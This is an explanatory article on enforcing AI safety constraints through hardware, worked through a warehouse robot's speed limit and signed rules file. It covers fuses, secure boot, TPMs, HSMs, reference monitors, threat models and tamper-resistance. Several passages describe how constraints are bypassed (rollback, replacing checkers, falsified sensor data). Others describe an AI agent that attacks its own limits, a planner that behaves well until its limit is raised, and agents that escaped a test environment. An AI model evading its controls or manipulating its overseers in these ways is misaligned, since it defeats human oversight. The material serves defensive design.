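# Keeping AI safety constraints in hardware: security modules, one-time-programmable memory and verified boot

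## What it means to keep a safety constraint in hardware

A safety constraint on an AI system is a rule, limit or authorisation requirement that the system's actions must satisfy. It is stored as data, such as a top speed, a list of permitted actions, or the key that authorises changes to that list. This data usually sits in an ordinary file, where anyone who controls the computer can rewrite it. Keeping a constraint in hardware means moving the data, or the component that applies it, to a place that the computer's software cannot alter: fuses inside a chip, a separate security chip, or a start-up process that runs only signed code. Makers of smart cards and pay-television boxes have long used such techniques. More recently, researchers have considered them for AI governance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews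 the components that AI chips would need.

Suppose an AI model plans a warehouse robot's motion and sends movement commands to a gateway computer, an ordinary machine with a general-purpose operating system. A program on the gateway checks each command against a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second (m/s) and a 4 KB rules file that the company's safety team has written and signed. It forwards only compliant commands to the motor controller. The gateway is the host, meaning the general-purpose computer that runs the AI system or the software around it. The checking program is the enforcement point, the component that checks an action against the constraint and can stop the action.

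If the limit is a line in a configuration file, anyone with administrator rights on the gateway can change it from 1.5 to 3.0. File permissions don't prevent this, because the operating system applies them and the administrator controls the operating system. The change could come from a shift manager who is behind on orders, an intruder with a stolen password, or the planning model itself, if someone has given it a command line on the gateway so that it can fix its own faults. The signed rules file is a little safer, because an administrator can't put a valid signature on an altered copy. But the program that checks the signature and the key it uses are on the same disk, so an administrator can replace either one.

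### The basic terms, applied to the robot

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash or digest. NIST, the US standards institute, calls its hash algorithms secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given digest, or two files with the same digest. Any change to a file almost certainly changes its digest. A 256-bit algorithm produces a 32-byte digest of the robot's 4 KB rules file, so a chip with very little protected memory can hold the digest while the file stays on the gateway's disk.

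A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The safety team holds the private key. The gateway needs only the public key, and an administrator who copies it gains nothing.

A signer computes a digital signature from a file and a private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, of February 2023, lists the two main purposes of signatures as detecting unauthorised changes and authenticating the signer. If an administrator alters one digit of the rules file, the check fails, and only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature for the altered file. However, a valid signature doesn't show that a file is current. Last year's rules file, with looser rules, still passes the check, and engineers call reinstalling it rollback. Signature schemes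 can also become outdated. NIST's *Digital Signatures* records two new standards from August 2024, both meant to resist future quantum computers, which matters if the robot's public key will be stored in memory that nobody can rewrite.

Checking the rules file takes a program and a public key, and something has to check those too. The chain of checks starts at the root of trust, the hardware or fixed code that is assumed to behave correctly. For the robot, this could be a little start-up code in the gateway chip's read-only memory, plus a hash of the safety team's public key. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST report on server platforms, Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) advise keeping the root as small as possible, since users have to take all of it on trust. They also note that nobody can patch an immutable root.

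A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates so that the host operating system can neither read nor alter the code and data inside. The gateway's checking program could run there, out of the administrator's reach. Its inputs would still come from outside, and Chabaud (2022) warns in *Setting Hardware Root-of-Trust from Edge to Cloud, and How to Use it* that a flaw in the driver that carries data into and out of the TEE can ruin the security of the whole system.

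Attestation is a signed report of which code or configuration a device has loaded. Bartock and colleagues describe a remote service that collects these reports from servers and compares their hashes with a list of approved values. The warehouse could run a similar service and withhold jobs from any gateway whose checking program or rules file has a hash that is not on the list. A person or another machine has to act on the report, because attestation does not block anything by itself.

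### Secret, unchanged, in force

People who call a stored value "secure" may mean that outsiders cannot read it, that nobody can change it, or that the system enforces it. The safety team's private key has to stay secret, because anyone with a copy can sign new rules. The robot's speed limit and the public key can be read by anyone, but the limit must stay at 1.5 and the key must stay unchanged. Chabaud describes servers from the French company Atos whose root of trust is a public key anchored in the silicon, and stresses that the integrity of such keys is critical even though everyone may read them. Encryption does not guarantee that integrity, because an administrator who cannot read an encrypted rules file can still swap it for an older encrypted copy.

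Whether the limit takes effect depends on the path a command takes from the planner to the motors. Suppose the company burns the value 1.5 into fuses in the gateway's chip so that nobody can raise it. An administrator then replaces the checking program with one that does not read the fuses. The robot now drives at 3 m/s, although an inspector who reads the fuses still finds 1.5.

Putting the comparison in a secure chip narrows this gap but does not close it. Secure cryptographic modules are small separate components that hold a key and compute with it. O'Gara and colleagues observe that a module's correct processing is of little use if someone has corrupted the input. On the gateway, altered software could submit a command of 1.2 m/s to the chip, get it approved, and then send the motors a command of 3 m/s. The trusted platform module (TPM), a standardised security chip or firmware component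 that stores keys, counters and boot measurements, has a similar limit. Chabaud notes that it cannot secure a computer's start-up on its own, because other code has to begin the measurements and use the results.

### Anderson's three conditions

The usual test for whether a rule is in force comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by users with different security clearances. The panel behind the report thought the defences against outsiders were largely adequate. It worried about malicious users who already have legitimate access and can program the machine. The robot's administrator is in much the same position, and so is a planning model with access to a command line.

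Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Every time a program refers to another program, to data or to a device, the monitor checks the reference against a list of what that user or program may do. One can draw the list as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. In the robot's matrix the planner has a row, the motors have a column, and the cell where they meet holds "drive, at up to 1.5 m/s". An enforcement point is a reference monitor for actions. Anderson set three conditions on whatever mechanism carries out the checks:

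- It must always be invoked. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other conditions themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof. As Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, adds, this covers alteration by hand as well as by program.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Attack exercises do not fill the gap, in Anderson's view: when a team of testers finds no flaw, the security of the system is simply unknown.

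The report applied the conditions to a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a simple reference monitor, a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write files, however, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Several penetration exercises against GCOS III had already succeeded, so it was not safe from tampering either.

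The robot's gateway described at the start fails in the same places. A technician who plugs a laptop into the motor controller bypasses the checking program, and so does any other software on the gateway that can open a connection to the controller. An administrator can alter the program. To work correctly, the program also depends on the whole operating system beneath it, which on a modern machine is much larger than GCOS III. Moving the limit into fuses protects the number but fixes none of these faults. Restricting the planner to a fixed set of movement commands helps, since an attacker who cannot program the machine has fewer tools, but Anderson points out that such a user can still probe for flaws with nonsensical parameters and unexpected interruptions.

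A more promising option is to put a small microcontroller on the only cable to the motor drives. If it runs a short fixed program that discards every command above 1.5 m/s, someone who controls the gateway can no longer change the top speed. The 4 KB rules file is harder to move to the microcontroller. A rule such as "no reversing in the loading bay" depends on the robot's location, and if the microcontroller gets that location through the gateway, an administrator can falsify it.

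Anderson also noted that the concept assumes that the system identifies its users reliably, that someone protects the equipment and communication lines, and that the hardware works. The Air Force could keep its computers behind guarded doors, but anyone on a warehouse floor could open a robot with ordinary tools, so the robot's designers have to specify how much physical interference each part should withstand.

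### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant, tamper-responsive

Tamper-evident measures, such as a numbered seal across the gateway's casing, let an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that interference has happened, but do not prevent it. The encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* requires the physical change to be irreversible and open to later audit, so a seal is useful only if someone inspects it. Tamper-resistant measures raise the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some but not all relevant attackers. Hard resin over the microcontroller, for example, will stop a bored employee but only delay a laboratory. Tamper-responsive measures act when they detect interference, for instance by erasing keys when someone opens the enclosure. These definitions follow O'Gara and colleagues, who call the last kind "tamper-respondent".

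*Tamper Events*, a page from Thales' product manual, describes how a hardware security module (HSM) responds to tampering. An HSM is a tamper-protected device that generates keys and uses them without releasing them. When someone opens the chassis, the module halts and deactivates its active partitions, the separate compartments where it keeps keys. If the owner has enabled the relevant policy, it also decommissions itself.

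Erasing a security module's contents in response to tampering protects secrets, because a stolen module is useless to the thief without its keys. But erasing a robot's speed limit may leave the robot with no limit at all. The motor controller therefore has to keep the robot still whenever the limit is missing or unreadable. False alarms then cost money because they stop the robot. O'Gara and colleagues raise the problem of false alarms for clusters of thousands of AI chips, where even a rare false alert per chip becomes an operational burden. A large fleet of robots would have the same problem.

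Anderson's condition uses a stronger word, "tamper-proof", which engineers tend to regard as an aspiration, according to *Tamper Evidence*. O'Gara and colleagues give it a usable meaning by requiring that tampering be impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. By that definition, a fuse in the microcontroller can be tamper-proof against an administrator who works over the network but not against a laboratory with a focused ion beam, a tool that can alter finished chips and that O'Gara and colleagues note is getting cheaper. Certification also has to be judged against particular threats. The levels of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, grade physical protection among other things, but Chabaud warns that a certified HSM can still be open to threats outside its security model.

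### What each kind of hardware does

One-time-programmable (OTP) memory is on-chip memory, such as fuses and antifuses, in which each bit can be changed only once and in only one direction. Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the next stage's signature and runs that stage only if the signature is valid. Bartock and colleagues class the trusted platform module (TPM) as a special type of hardware security module (HSM), but the warehouse would use the two differently. A TPM belongs to one gateway and holds evidence of what that gateway loaded at start-up, while an HSM would stay with the safety team and sign each new version of the rules file.

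| Hardware | What it stores | What it can refuse to do | What it leaves to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTP memory | A few fixed values, such as the 1.5 m/s limit or the hash of a public key | Return a programmed bit to its earlier state | Reading the value and obeying it |
| Secure boot | Nothing of its own; it relies on a public key, or the hash of one, in OTP or read-only memory | Run a stage whose signature does not verify | Everything the software does once it is running |
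| TPM | Keys, counters and hashes of what the gateway loaded at start-up | Release a key or other secret when those hashes differ from the expected ones | Starting the measurements and acting on the results |
| HSM | Private keys, such as the one that signs the rules file | Sign without the required authorisation; hand over a key | Deciding what to submit for signing; checking signatures on the gateway |
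| TEE | Code and data in use, such as the checking program and the current limit | Let the operating system read or alter its contents | Calling it, supplying true inputs and passing its answer to the motors |

Of the five, the TEE is the natural place on the gateway to compare each command with the limit. The gateway's ordinary software still carries the command into the TEE and the answer out, so the TEE meets Anderson's first condition only if the motor controller rejects every command that lacks the TEE's approval.

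## Choosing which constraints to fix and which attackers to plan for

The microcontroller on the robot's motor cable has a few kilobytes of memory and receives only the commands that pass through it. It can still compare a commanded speed with 1.5, look a command up in a list of permitted commands, verify a signature with a stored public key, compare a file's hash with a stored hash, and count events. Each of these checks takes a few inputs in a known format and always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so engineers can test it thoroughly. Constraints that reduce to such checks are candidates for hardware.

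The company also wants the robot to do no harm and the planning model to report near misses honestly, but no small device can judge whether they have done so. To tell whether a movement is harmful, the device would need data on who is standing nearby, what is on the pallet and what would happen if the robot stayed where it is. To tell whether a report is honest, it would need a true account of the event and a way to distinguish a lie from a mistake. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) make a similar distinction between facts and judgments in *Resourced Authority*, which describes a design that lets the people affected by an AI agent decide whether it may keep running. One part of their verifier attests facts and a separate part judges what the facts mean, and findings of harm stay open to challenge.

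Designers can replace part of a vague rule with measurable limits. A maximum speed, a maximum load and a minimum distance from people cover some of what "do no harm" was meant to, although a robot that obeys all three can still push a pallet off a ledge at walking pace. The minimum distance has the same weakness as the loading-bay rule. Any chip can compare a measured distance with two metres, but the measurement may come from a camera program on the gateway.

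The company can make sure that it is running the planning model it tested by checking the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The gateway hashes the weights file, which may be many gigabytes, compares the result with a 32-byte digest in protected memory and refuses to load the file if the two differ. This check does not fix the planner's behaviour, which also depends on its inputs. Even when the digest matches, the planner can produce a different plan if a sensor fails, the order system sends an oddly worded instruction, or an engineer connects the planner to a new tool.

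### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A device cannot enforce some rules even when it can read all the relevant data. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) derives the limits of mechanisms that observe a running system, the target, step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and the microcontroller all belong to this class. Such a mechanism must decide from the steps so far, without information about what the target will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

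From this, Schneider derives three requirements that a rule has to meet before a monitor of this kind can enforce it:

- The rule must judge each run of the target on its own, without reference to other possible runs.
- If the rule forbids a run that stops at a certain point, it must also forbid every continuation of that run. The target might really stop there, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will make up for it.
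- If the rule forbids a run, some finite opening part of the run must already break the rule. Otherwise the monitor would never reach a moment at which to act.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties, and they state that some "bad thing" never happens. More exactly, a set G of permitted runs is a safety property if every run outside G begins with a finite sequence of steps that no continuation can turn into a run in G. A monitor that can only halt its target enforces only safety properties. Basin et al. (2012) condense the result into two conditions: the sequence of actions is enough to decide whether a run complies, and nothing bad happens at any point in a compliant run.

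The rule "never drive faster than 1.5 m/s" qualifies. If the fortieth command in a run is for 2 m/s, then i is 40, and nothing the robot does afterwards can repair the violation. Rules that depend on past events can also qualify. Suppose the robot must refuse all drive commands after someone presses the emergency stop, until a technician resets it. The monitor only has to store one bit, which the stop button sets and the reset clears, and block drive commands while the bit is set. Schneider gives an example with the same structure, in which a program may not send messages after it has read a certain file.

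A monitor cannot enforce the rule "deliver every pallet that you pick up". While the robot is still carrying a pallet, it could deliver it later, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than serving that customer, but it cannot make the seller serve.

Adding a deadline does not always make a rule enforceable. "Deliver within ten minutes" is a safety property, since the violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor that can only halt the robot cannot enforce it, because the clock keeps running. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. If the company instead requires delivery within 500 commands, the monitor can enforce the rule by freezing the robot after the 500th, but this is useless to the warehouse if the pallet is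 still on the robot's forks. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some further rules, but they are more complicated devices.

Confidentiality fails for a different reason. Suppose the robot's routes must not reveal which customer's order it is collecting. Nobody can tell from one route whether the robot obeys this rule, because that depends on the routes it would have taken for other customers. According to Schneider, mechanisms that claim to prevent such leaks enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one. For example, the robot could drive the same loop for every order, which would prevent the leak but waste a lot of time.

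Even for rules that qualify, the monitor must have enough control to stop its target. A loaded robot keeps rolling for a while after commands cease, so the microcontroller has to reject a command before the motors act on it, and the motor controller has to brake when no valid command arrives. The written rule must also cover every way to perform the forbidden act. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes all the ways to send one, some of them deep in the system. The robot may have an ordinary drive command, a separate command that technicians use to nudge it forward, and a wheel diameter setting used to convert motor revolutions into metres per second. A limit on the drive command alone doesn't restrict the technicians' command or changes to the wheel diameter setting.

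### Who might attack

An engineer can judge whether a storage place is good enough only after naming the person or program that might interfere with it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report on AI chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company that wants to evade a regulation. This definition also suits the robot, whose designers should consider five adversaries.

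- A remote intruder comes in over the network with a stolen password or through a software flaw. The intruder can rewrite whatever the gateway's software can rewrite, but can't unplug a cable.
- A malicious administrator has the same powers without having to break in. Administrators also have old copies of validly signed files and may know when the inspectors are due.
- The device's owner can open the casing, replace chips and rewire the motors. Many security products leave this person out of account. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that current TEEs rest on trust in the manufacturer and on the assumption that people with physical access will not attack.
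- The constraint's own author may sign a bad rule by mistake, for money or under pressure from a manager. Every signature check will then pass, because the signature is genuine.
- An AI agent that can run code on the host starts with whatever permissions someone gave it and can try many approaches quickly. It can't use a screwdriver, though it might persuade a technician to use one.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how OpenAI's own agents left their test environment and broke into another company's systems, so AI agents are no longer hypothetical attackers.

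The owner changes the problem more than the other four. Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, whereas a chip that enforces a regulation may have to withstand attacks by its own user. A warehouse company that owns the robot and wants the speed limit has no reason to attack its own microcontroller, but if it leases the robot to a customer who is paid by the pallet, that customer has both physical access and a motive to remove the limit.

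Besides their access, attackers differ in how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. The company's own night shift probably belongs in the first setting and the leasing customer in the second. A thief who has taken the robot to another country belongs in the third, at least in not caring about discovery.

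Designers can use weaker hardware when attackers fear being caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying AI agreements, draws on a model of covert adversaries by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. It says cheating is deterred when the probability of detection, multiplied by the cost of being caught, exceeds the expected gain from cheating. Suppose the leasing customer would earn an extra $50,000 a year by running the robots at 3 m/s, but would lose a contract worth $1 million if caught. Cheating would then lose money on average if the chance of detection were above 5% a year. Numbered seals and a couple of surprise inspections might achieve that. CNAS also thinks tamper-evident hardware could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible, but warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced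 attacker with physical access.

The calculation offers little reassurance against an AI agent, which has no contract to lose and may not be deterred by the risk of detection. The cautious choice is to assume that the agent will attack over the network even if it will be detected, and will keep trying indefinitely, but has no physical access to the hardware.

### Three grades of permanence

The designers also have to decide who, if anyone, may change each constraint later. A constraint can be permanent, tighten-only, or changeable with the approval of a quorum of key holders (M of N).

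The hash of the safety team's public key is the usual example of a value to fix for the life of the chip, because anyone who can replace that key can sign any rules they like.

Tighten-only constraints can become stricter but never looser. This is sound because, by Schneider's result, forbidding additional runs can never break a safety property. If the speed limit falls from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s, every run that the new limit allows also complied with the old one. One-way fuses suit this grade well, and the section on one-time-programmable memory covers the encoding. A list of permitted commands can work the same way if the company can remove entries but not add any.

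Tightening a rule can also be dangerous. As Schneider warns, a stricter rule may forbid runs that the original allowed, and in the extreme case it forbids every run. An attacker who can tighten the limit freely can set it to zero, and nobody can raise it again. Tightening therefore needs authorisation too, though perhaps from one key holder instead of three. A tighten-only mechanism also has to reject any change that is stricter in one place and looser in another, such as a new rule that allows 1.0 m/s in the aisles and 1.8 m/s in the yard.

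A quorum can change the rules as needs change. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a proposal for AI chips on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, describes a certified layer of firmware that checks compliance with whatever rules a multilateral process decides. The memo also requires that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering. Both are needed, because a vote on the rules achieves nothing if one person can disable the component that applies them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility of chips that require cryptographic consent from several parties. To avoid single points of failure, it proposes building thousands of security blocks into each chip, each of which checks for a valid authorisation.

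Designers can also combine the grades. In the scheme that Chandra and colleagues propose, people use a special voting currency to support either running an AI agent or stopping it. The agent then receives the amount of computing power that the vote supports, up to a safety ceiling that comes from outside evaluation and that no vote can raise. For the robot, the working speed limit in m/s would be min(1.5, q), where 1.5 is stored in fuses and q is the quorum's current choice. If the quorum chooses 1.2, the limit drops to 1.2 m/s, but someone who steals enough keys to set q to 3 can raise it only to 1.5 m/s.

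### The argument over permanence

The case for permanence is that nobody can relax the rule under pressure. A shift manager with late orders can press the safety team to raise a limit, and an intruder can blackmail one of its members, but neither will succeed if the team can't raise it. A quorum only makes such pressure harder to apply, since the attacker needs to reach three people instead of one. Permanence is also the only way to stop a constraint's author from changing it later. The argument is strongest where a single failure can't be undone. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their voting scheme and leave it to the ceiling.

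If a rule can be changed, the AI agent it governs might also manipulate the people who vote on changes. Chandra and colleagues give the agent no vote, but they treat its past behaviour, which it controls, as one of the strongest signals voters have. A planner could drive impeccably until the quorum raises its limit, or write persuasive reports on the benefits of a higher one. Chandra and colleagues call such manipulation the central open problem of their design.

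Making a constraint permanent also makes any mistakes in it permanent. If an engineer burns in a speed limit of 15 m/s instead of 1.5, the fuses will prevent anyone from correcting it. The checker may be faulty as well. If a program in read-only memory misreads negative speeds, the robot will be able to exceed the limit in reverse until someone replaces the chip. Replacing chips is practical for one robot but expensive for a thousand, and an owner who can replace the chip legitimately can also do so to escape the rule. Circumstances change too. O'Gara and colleagues value flexible mechanisms because they expect shifts in how developers train and run AI to alter which quantities regulators need to track.

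Correcting mistakes requires a change key, and whoever holds it has power over everyone who depends on the device. In the architecture that CNAS sketches for AI chips, users must install updates that repair security flaws, so whoever signs the updates could force any other rule on them in the same way. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much power to restrict chips could misuse it, hinder legitimate business or infringe personal freedoms. Requiring a quorum spreads this power among more people but does not remove it, and the method of counting votes affects who benefits. Chandra and colleagues add up the square roots of the contributions on each side and square the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each (a score of 100) therefore outweigh one objector who gives 36 (a score of 36), even though the supporters give only 20 units in total.

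For most constraints, it is better to permanently fix only a loose ceiling, which the company is confident it will never need to exceed, and the key that authorises everything else. A quorum should be able to change detailed rules, because they are more likely to be wrong. Permanence does the most harm when a rule is too lax, so a sensible default is to allow numeric limits to be tightened but never loosened, provided that the first value is not too strict.

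The table applies this to a robot that the company owns and runs in its own warehouse. There are five key holders, and any three form a quorum. If the company leased its robots out, the owner's row would have to list much stronger hardware.

| Constraint | Storage place | Permanence | Main attacker | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed of 1.5 m/s | OTP memory in the microcontroller on the motor cable | Tighten-only | Malicious administrator | Someone who opens the robot can bypass the microcontroller |
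| List of permitted movement commands | The microcontroller's read-only program | Fixed for ever | AI agent running code on the gateway | Harmful sequences of permitted commands |
| Only signed software may start | Hash of the safety team's public key, in the gateway chip's OTP memory | Fixed for ever | Remote intruder | Flaws in the signed software itself |
| Oldest version of the rules file that the gateway may use | A counter in the TPM | Tighten-only | Malicious administrator with last year's file | Altered software can ignore the counter |
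| Zone rules, such as no reversing in the loading bay | Signed rules file on the gateway's disk | Changeable by a quorum | The constraint's author, acting alone | The gateway can supply a false location |
| Three of five key holders must approve new rules | The safety team's HSM | Changeable by a quorum | The constraint's author, acting alone | Three holders can agree on a bad rule |
| Only the tested planning model may run | Digest of the weights, in the signed rules file | Changeable by a quorum | Remote intruder who swaps the weights | The tested model can still plan badly |
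| No movement without the microcontroller's approval | A secret key in protected memory in the microcontroller and the motor controller | Fixed for ever | Owner with physical access | The owner can replace both parts |

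## Writing limits and keys into one-time-programmable memory

Of the constraints in the table above, the top speed and the hash of the safety team's public key belong in OTP memory. OTP memory comes in several kinds, which differ in who can write to them and how easily someone with a microscope can read them.

### How a chip holds a permanent bit

In mask ROM, the factory builds the bits into the chip's wiring. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the cheapest option at high volumes. Only the manufacturer can choose the contents, so mask ROM suits devices such as game consoles, where the same company signs all the software. It is a poor place for secrets because enthusiasts who preserve old video games already read mask ROMs from images of the chip.

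The warehouse company buys finished chips, so it needs memory that it can program itself, such as electrical fuses. In some of these, a strong current melts a thin metal link, as in a car fuse. In others, the current displaces silicide, a low-resistance coating on a strip of silicon. In one published design, this raises the resistance from 150 ohms to more than 3,000, so the chip can easily tell a programmed fuse from an unprogrammed one.

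An antifuse is a very thin insulating layer between two conductors, and the cell reads 0 while the layer is intact. To write a 1, a circuit on the chip applies roughly 6 to 10.5 volts, well above the normal supply, which punctures the layer and lets current through. Modern antifuses use the insulating layer of an ordinary transistor, so they need no extra manufacturing steps. The cell that Zonenberg and colleagues examined has a thick insulating layer beside the thin one, and the programming voltage ruptures only the thin layer. To read the cell, the chip applies a lower voltage to one side and checks whether it reaches the other.

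No circuit on the chip can repair a punctured insulator or a melted link, so each bit can go from 0 to 1 but not back. The chip maker Microchip says that bits in its own OTP memory are 0 by default and 1 once programmed. Damage can also change bits to 1, as happened to every antifuse in one sample that Zonenberg and colleagues milled with an argon ion beam.

### Error correction, locks and provisioning

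The RP2350, a microcontroller that the British company Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024, costs about a dollar and has unusually open documentation. The product brief, *RP2350* (Raspberry Pi, 2024), lists 8 KB of antifuse memory. The security firm IOActive examined the memory's layout, which *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) describes as 64 pages of 64 rows, with 24 bits in each row. Software can treat a row as 24 raw bits, or as 16 bits of data and 8 bits for error correction.

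Error correction repairs misread bits but usually prevents later changes. A single parity bit, the simplest code, shows why, though it only detects errors. The parity bit makes the total number of ones even, so the data 10000 gets a parity bit of 1. If someone later burns the data to 10001, the parity bit should be 0, but it is already 1 and cannot be changed back. Longer codes, which have more check bits, have the same problem.

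The RP2350 therefore keeps its page locks in raw rows. Each lock has three states (read and write, read only, no access), and owners must be able to burn it from one state to the next, according to the forum thread *OTP whitelabel options for RP2350 boards*. Each row holds three copies of the same byte, and the chip takes a majority vote on each bit. The vote lets owners set bits independently, according to Embassy, an open-source software project that documents the chip's registers.

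Plin (2026) explains in *Shoot on (Core)Sight* that the chip keeps eight copies of each of its most critical switches, such as the one that disables debugging, and treats a switch as set if at least three copies read 1. A fault would have to make six of the eight copies read 0 for a fully burned switch to look unburned. The low threshold is sensible because a switch that wrongly reads as set only makes the chip stricter.

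Provisioning is the first writing of keys and settings into a new chip, and the order of the steps matters. The company should first write the hash and the speed limit, read them back and compare them with the intended values. It should do this before burning the switches that make signatures compulsory and disable the debug port, a connection through which engineers can halt the processor and read its memory. If the hash is wrong once signatures are compulsory, the chip will refuse every program for good. The company should set the locks last. Until it does, anyone at the programming station can substitute a different hash, so someone outside the production team should check a sample of the finished chips.

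### Why the rules themselves stay outside

A 4 KB rules file would fill half of the RP2350's OTP memory, and its first revision would fill the other half. A hash of the safety team's public key takes only 32 bytes. Docs.rs' *rp-pac 7.0.0*, the documentation of a software library for the chip, shows such hashes in 16-bit pieces, each in an error-corrected row. Once the hash is burned in, the chip can check any number of signed files through the start-up chain that the next section describes. The public key can stay on the gateway's disk, because the chip can hash it and compare the result with the burned value before using the key.

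Burning more bits into a stored key hash is also unlikely to let an attacker substitute their own key. A 256-bit hash has about 128 ones. An attacker who can only add ones needs a public key whose hash already has a one in each of those places, and a randomly generated key has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of qualifying. The attacker can still corrupt the hash, which would make the chip reject every key.

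The hash is as permanent as the limit. If the safety team loses its private key, nobody can sign new rules for the robot. If a thief copies the key, the robot will accept the thief's rules until someone replaces the chip. The RP2350 has room for several boot keys, so the team could register a reserve key and keep its private half in another building. The team should also lock any empty slots, since an intruder who can write to one may be able to register their own key.

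### A speed limit that can only fall

Suppose the microcontroller stores the robot's speed limit in tenths of a metre per second, using five bits that all start at 0. Five bits can represent the numbers from 0 to 31, so the limit can range from 0 to 3.1 m/s.

In plain binary, a limit of 1.5 m/s is stored as 15, or 01111. Anyone who can program the memory can burn the leftmost bit, which is still 0, to get 11111, or 31, and the robot may then drive at 3.1 m/s. The memory has worked correctly, since no bit has gone back to 0. The fault is in the encoding, because burning a bit always makes a binary number larger, and here a larger number means a looser limit.

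The remedy is to store how far the limit is below a ceiling of 3.1 m/s. If r is the stored number, the limit in metres per second is (31 − r)/10. For a limit of 1.5 m/s, r is 16, or 10000 in binary. Burning one of the other four bits adds 8, 4, 2 or 1 to r, which lowers the limit by 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 or 0.1 m/s. An attacker with full control of the programming circuit can use it to slow or stop the robot, but not to raise its speed limit.

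| What the microcontroller reads | Plain binary | Limit | Reduction from 3.1 m/s | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value as programmed | 01111 | 1.5 m/s | 10000 | 1.5 m/s |
| The value after one more burn | 11111 | 3.1 m/s | 11000 (for example) | 0.7 m/s |
| All ones | 11111 | 3.1 m/s | 11111 | 0 m/s |
| All zeros | 00000 | 0 m/s | 00000 | 3.1 m/s |

As the company repeatedly tightens the limit, the available steps become coarser. From 10000 it can reach any lower limit in one step. If it chooses 1.2 m/s, r becomes 19, or 10011, and only the bits worth 8 and 4 remain unburned. The next limits available are 0.8, 0.4 and 0 m/s, so the company can no longer choose 1.1 m/s. It can avoid this problem by using 31 fuses and lowering the limit by 0.1 m/s for each one it burns. The 26 extra fuses would use a tiny share of the RP2350's more than 98,000 bits.

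The last row of the table shows a more serious drawback of the reduction encoding. A blank read gives the loosest limit, and it can come from an unprogrammed chip or from a fault while the chip is reading its memory. The designers can catch it by storing the complement, 01111, next to 10000 and requiring each bit to differ from its partner. A blank read then fails the check, and the robot stays still. But the complement also prevents the designers from tightening the limit later. A limit of 1.2 m/s would need the pair 10011 and 01100, so two bits of the old complement would have to return from 1 to 0.

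As a compromise, the company can burn a marker bit during provisioning and have the microcontroller reject any value that lacks it. This catches a completely blank read and still allows the limit to be lowered later, but it misses a fault that loses one bit of the limit and leaves the marker intact. Storing three copies and taking a majority vote helps with that fault. Three copies of a five-bit limit and its marker take 18 bits and fit in one raw row. If the robot will never need a lower limit, storing the limit's full complement is the better check.

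The designers could also lower the ceiling to 1.5 m/s, so that a blank read gives 1.5 m/s instead of 3.1. The ceiling would then be part of the microcontroller's fixed program, so a robot with a different top speed would need a different program. A blank read would still cancel any later reduction.

### Counting versions with fuses

The microcontroller can block rollback to older signed software with a counter made of fuses, which records the oldest version it will run. To retire old versions, the company burns one more fuse, and the number of burned fuses becomes the minimum version number. Engineers call this scheme a thermometer code. Plain binary wouldn't work because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would require two bits to return to 0, and a burned fuse can't be reset.

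The counter eventually runs out. With 64 fuses, it lasts 16 years at four updates a year, but only about two and a half years at one update every two weeks. The company should burn a fuse only when an old version has a flaw serious enough to justify blocking it. It should also wait until the new version has started successfully, because otherwise a faulty update could leave the chip with nothing it can run. A counter in the TPM is more practical for the rules file, which may change every week.

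The RP2350 has such a counter, which Embassy's *Struct rp_pac::otp_data_raw::OtpDataRaw* lists as a 48-bit thermometer counter for the boot version, with redundant copies. At four updates a year, it would last 12 years. Other chips store the version number directly. Microchip's *Bootstrap Version Packet* describes a record in OTP memory that holds the lowest version the chip will load from external memory.

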